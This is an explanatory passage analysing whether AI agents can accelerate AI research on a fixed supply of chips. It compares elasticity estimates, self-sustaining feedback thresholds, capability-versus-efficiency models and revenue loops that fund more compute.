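Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so *F* = 1. Agents then multiply its research labour by 100 while experimental compute stays fixed.

- With σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and *F* = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98.
- With σ = 2, the exponent is ½, and *F* = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25.

The same hundredfold increase in labour therefore doubles research effort in one case and raises it thirtyfold in the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so research effort rises tenfold.

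| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Extra researchers help a little by planning experiments more carefully, but they cannot raise research effort above a fixed ceiling, however many are added. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing experiments. The ceiling depends on the weight given to experimental compute. At σ = 0.5, if that weight were 0.9 instead of 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 11%. If it were 0.1, unlimited labour could raise research effort tenfold.

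### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to find σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, its mix of inputs should follow their prices:

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With σ = 2 the company would use four times as much compute per researcher, and with σ = 0.5 only 1.4 times as much.

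Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. With that value, a hundredfold increase in labour in the worked example would raise research effort about 35-fold. If this estimate is right, agents can largely make up for a shortage of chips, and the argument about experimental compute no longer supports the case against.

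Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the possibility that experiments must grow with the models to be convincing. They replaced experimental compute with the number of near-frontier-scale experiments it allows, which is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, a hundredfold increase in labour achieves nothing without more experiments, as we would expect if the case against is right.

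The estimates differ because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, since models grew faster than compute prices fell. In both calculations, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. If companies spend a larger share on compute as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace other inputs, but if they spend a larger share on experiments as those get more expensive, they probably cannot do without them.

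Experiments can inform work at the frontier without being run at full size. If researchers can judge an idea at a thousandth of the size, each unit of compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't change the estimate of σ as long as the fraction stays constant. But agents that learned to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments would in effect increase the supply of compute, so they would still be useful even if σ were near zero.

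A single elasticity probably won't fit all research. Researchers can test a new kernel in minutes on one chip, because it performs the same calculation whatever the rest of the model does. They need to test a network design at several sizes if its advantage depends on scale. If elasticity does vary in this way, agents that are short of chips will make more progress on kernels than on designs, and kernels have less room for improvement.

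Either estimate could be wrong, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year went on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one for frontier-scale experiments could be "badly wrong".

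| Data or method | σ for compute and labour | σ for frontier-scale experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but changing the compute prices moves the first estimate below 1, where compute becomes a bottleneck in theory. This might matter little in practice. With equal weights and σ = 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labour still raises research effort sevenfold, and the most that extra labour alone could achieve is over 300 times the starting level. But with the near-zero estimates, extra labour can barely raise research effort above that level.

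Research effort is also not the same as progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

*A*^φ × *F*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms already found. The exponent φ shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If σ is above 1, algorithmic progress could become explosive on a fixed supply of chips when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research considers possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

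### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ. They ask how much research speeds up when models improve, whatever the reason. Progress is self-sustaining, in their definition, if AI can keep accelerating it without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This requires

(return to research) × (research gain per point of capability) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

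They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and fill in the terms as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
2. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect.
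3. The research gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%.

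If algorithms become three times as efficient, these figures imply that the index rises by about 7 points and research effort grows 1.9-fold. But another tripling would need three times the research effort, so the next round would improve efficiency only 1.9-fold, and the one after that about 1.4-fold. If each point raised research effort by 15%, each round would be as large as the last.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that faster staff do not speed up research in proportion, because labour is only one of its inputs. An earlier study they cite found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% a point.

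But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, which an average doesn't show. If AI had given researchers no help over the first 8 of the 16 points, the remaining 8 would each have been worth over 17%, which is above the threshold. The 15% is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source of the estimate | Research gain needed per point |
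|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15% |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all software | 7% |

With Epoch AI's figure, the estimated 9% would already meet the threshold. But that figure includes better data, so counting what laboratories spend on data would raise the threshold again. So Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong.

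Agents could still be important if the threshold is not met. At 9% per point, an initial 1% increase in research effort improves the models, which adds more effort, and so on until the total increase is a little over 2%. The threshold also assumes that laboratories have stopped adding compute, but they are still adding it. The case against automating AI research with language models depends on agents contributing little while compute grows, and a loop that more than doubles the effect of other inputs would contradict that.

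Equally, fast progress would not show that the loop is self-sustaining. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop's strength with the rate at which research gets harder. This gives a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will spread. In his basic model, more compute speeds up progress without changing that number, so METR's finding that progress has doubled is compatible with a weak loop. A strong loop would also take time to become visible, because an improvement can help research only once it is in a working model. If each development cycle took six months and multiplied an improvement's effect by 1.5, that effect could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many chips the laboratory had.

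Scale-dependent gains are another problem for Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute. In an appendix, they consider an extreme alternative in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithm, *A*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the laboratory has more compute. Agents working with fixed compute would therefore soon stop making progress.

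They also suggest in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. Agents with a fixed supply of compute could instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories do.

### More capable agents and cheaper agents

Chips limit automated research in another way, because the agents themselves run on them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli's October paper focuses on this limit and reaches a more hopeful result than Cunningham and colleagues do.

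Many economic models treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that these models imply that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks. More capable AI can do a larger share of them, and more efficient AI can do more work on those tasks with the same chips. In this model, research accelerates on a fixed supply of chips only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, since neither can replace the other.

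With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited copies of an AI that could do only half of research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold. If the AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Anthropic's 26% would give a limit of about 2.2-fold if AI could do those tasks alone, but leading them under supervision does not show that it can.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a language model completes with 50% success. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. In Tadepalli's economic model, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, and roughly half of the growth comes from software instead of compute. Capability is therefore improving at 3.45 times the necessary rate. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07,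 which barely meets the condition.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. The ranges reflect disagreement in the published evidence, not known odds, so this figure is not a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency progress affected the result most. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

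Tadepalli's result puts the loop closer to the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues' 9% does. It also suggests that the cost of running agents will limit automated research more than their abilities will. But Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so the calculation shows only what could happen if experiments were not a bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate is right, cheaper agents would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

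An experiment by METR also casts doubt on the importance of cheaper agents. Cunningham and colleagues describe how agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already worked on extensively. People needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars, including the cost of chips. Cheaper agents would have reached the same plateau for less money, and only better agents could have gone beyond it. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is slight evidence against Tadepalli's ranking, but it does concern real research.

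### AI that pays for more compute

All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed to test whether software alone could sustain the acceleration. But a laboratory whose agents improve its models can also sell the better models and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model, so that capability raises revenue, revenue pays for compute and data, and these raise capability again. The strength of this loop adds to the strength of the software loop, so together they could pass the threshold even if neither does alone.

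If the agents' discoveries help to pay for chips, the agents are responsible for some of the growth in compute. The argument that the bitter lesson counts against automation then can't treat that growth as entirely separate from the discoveries it is expected to dwarf. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the dependence on compute explicit, saying that the trend towards automated research points to a system that can design its own successor "given enough compute".

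Cunningham and colleagues say the loop already operates at individual companies, and they estimate that revenue at AI companies is growing around threefold a year. But investors still fund most of the companies' spending, and their expectations can change faster than the technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Public opposition can also slow the loop. Local resistance led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

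One company can also buy chips that another would have used, which doesn't increase the world's supply. To increase that supply, AI would have to help make chips or energy cheaper, as Pandey proposes, or earn enough to pay for new factories. Cunningham and colleagues leave research on hardware to future work and expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

People outside the laboratories can look for signs of faster algorithmic progress in the price of compute. Better algorithms make each chip more valuable, so prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Todd thought prices might already be rising in 2026, but they would also rise if more people wanted to use the existing models.
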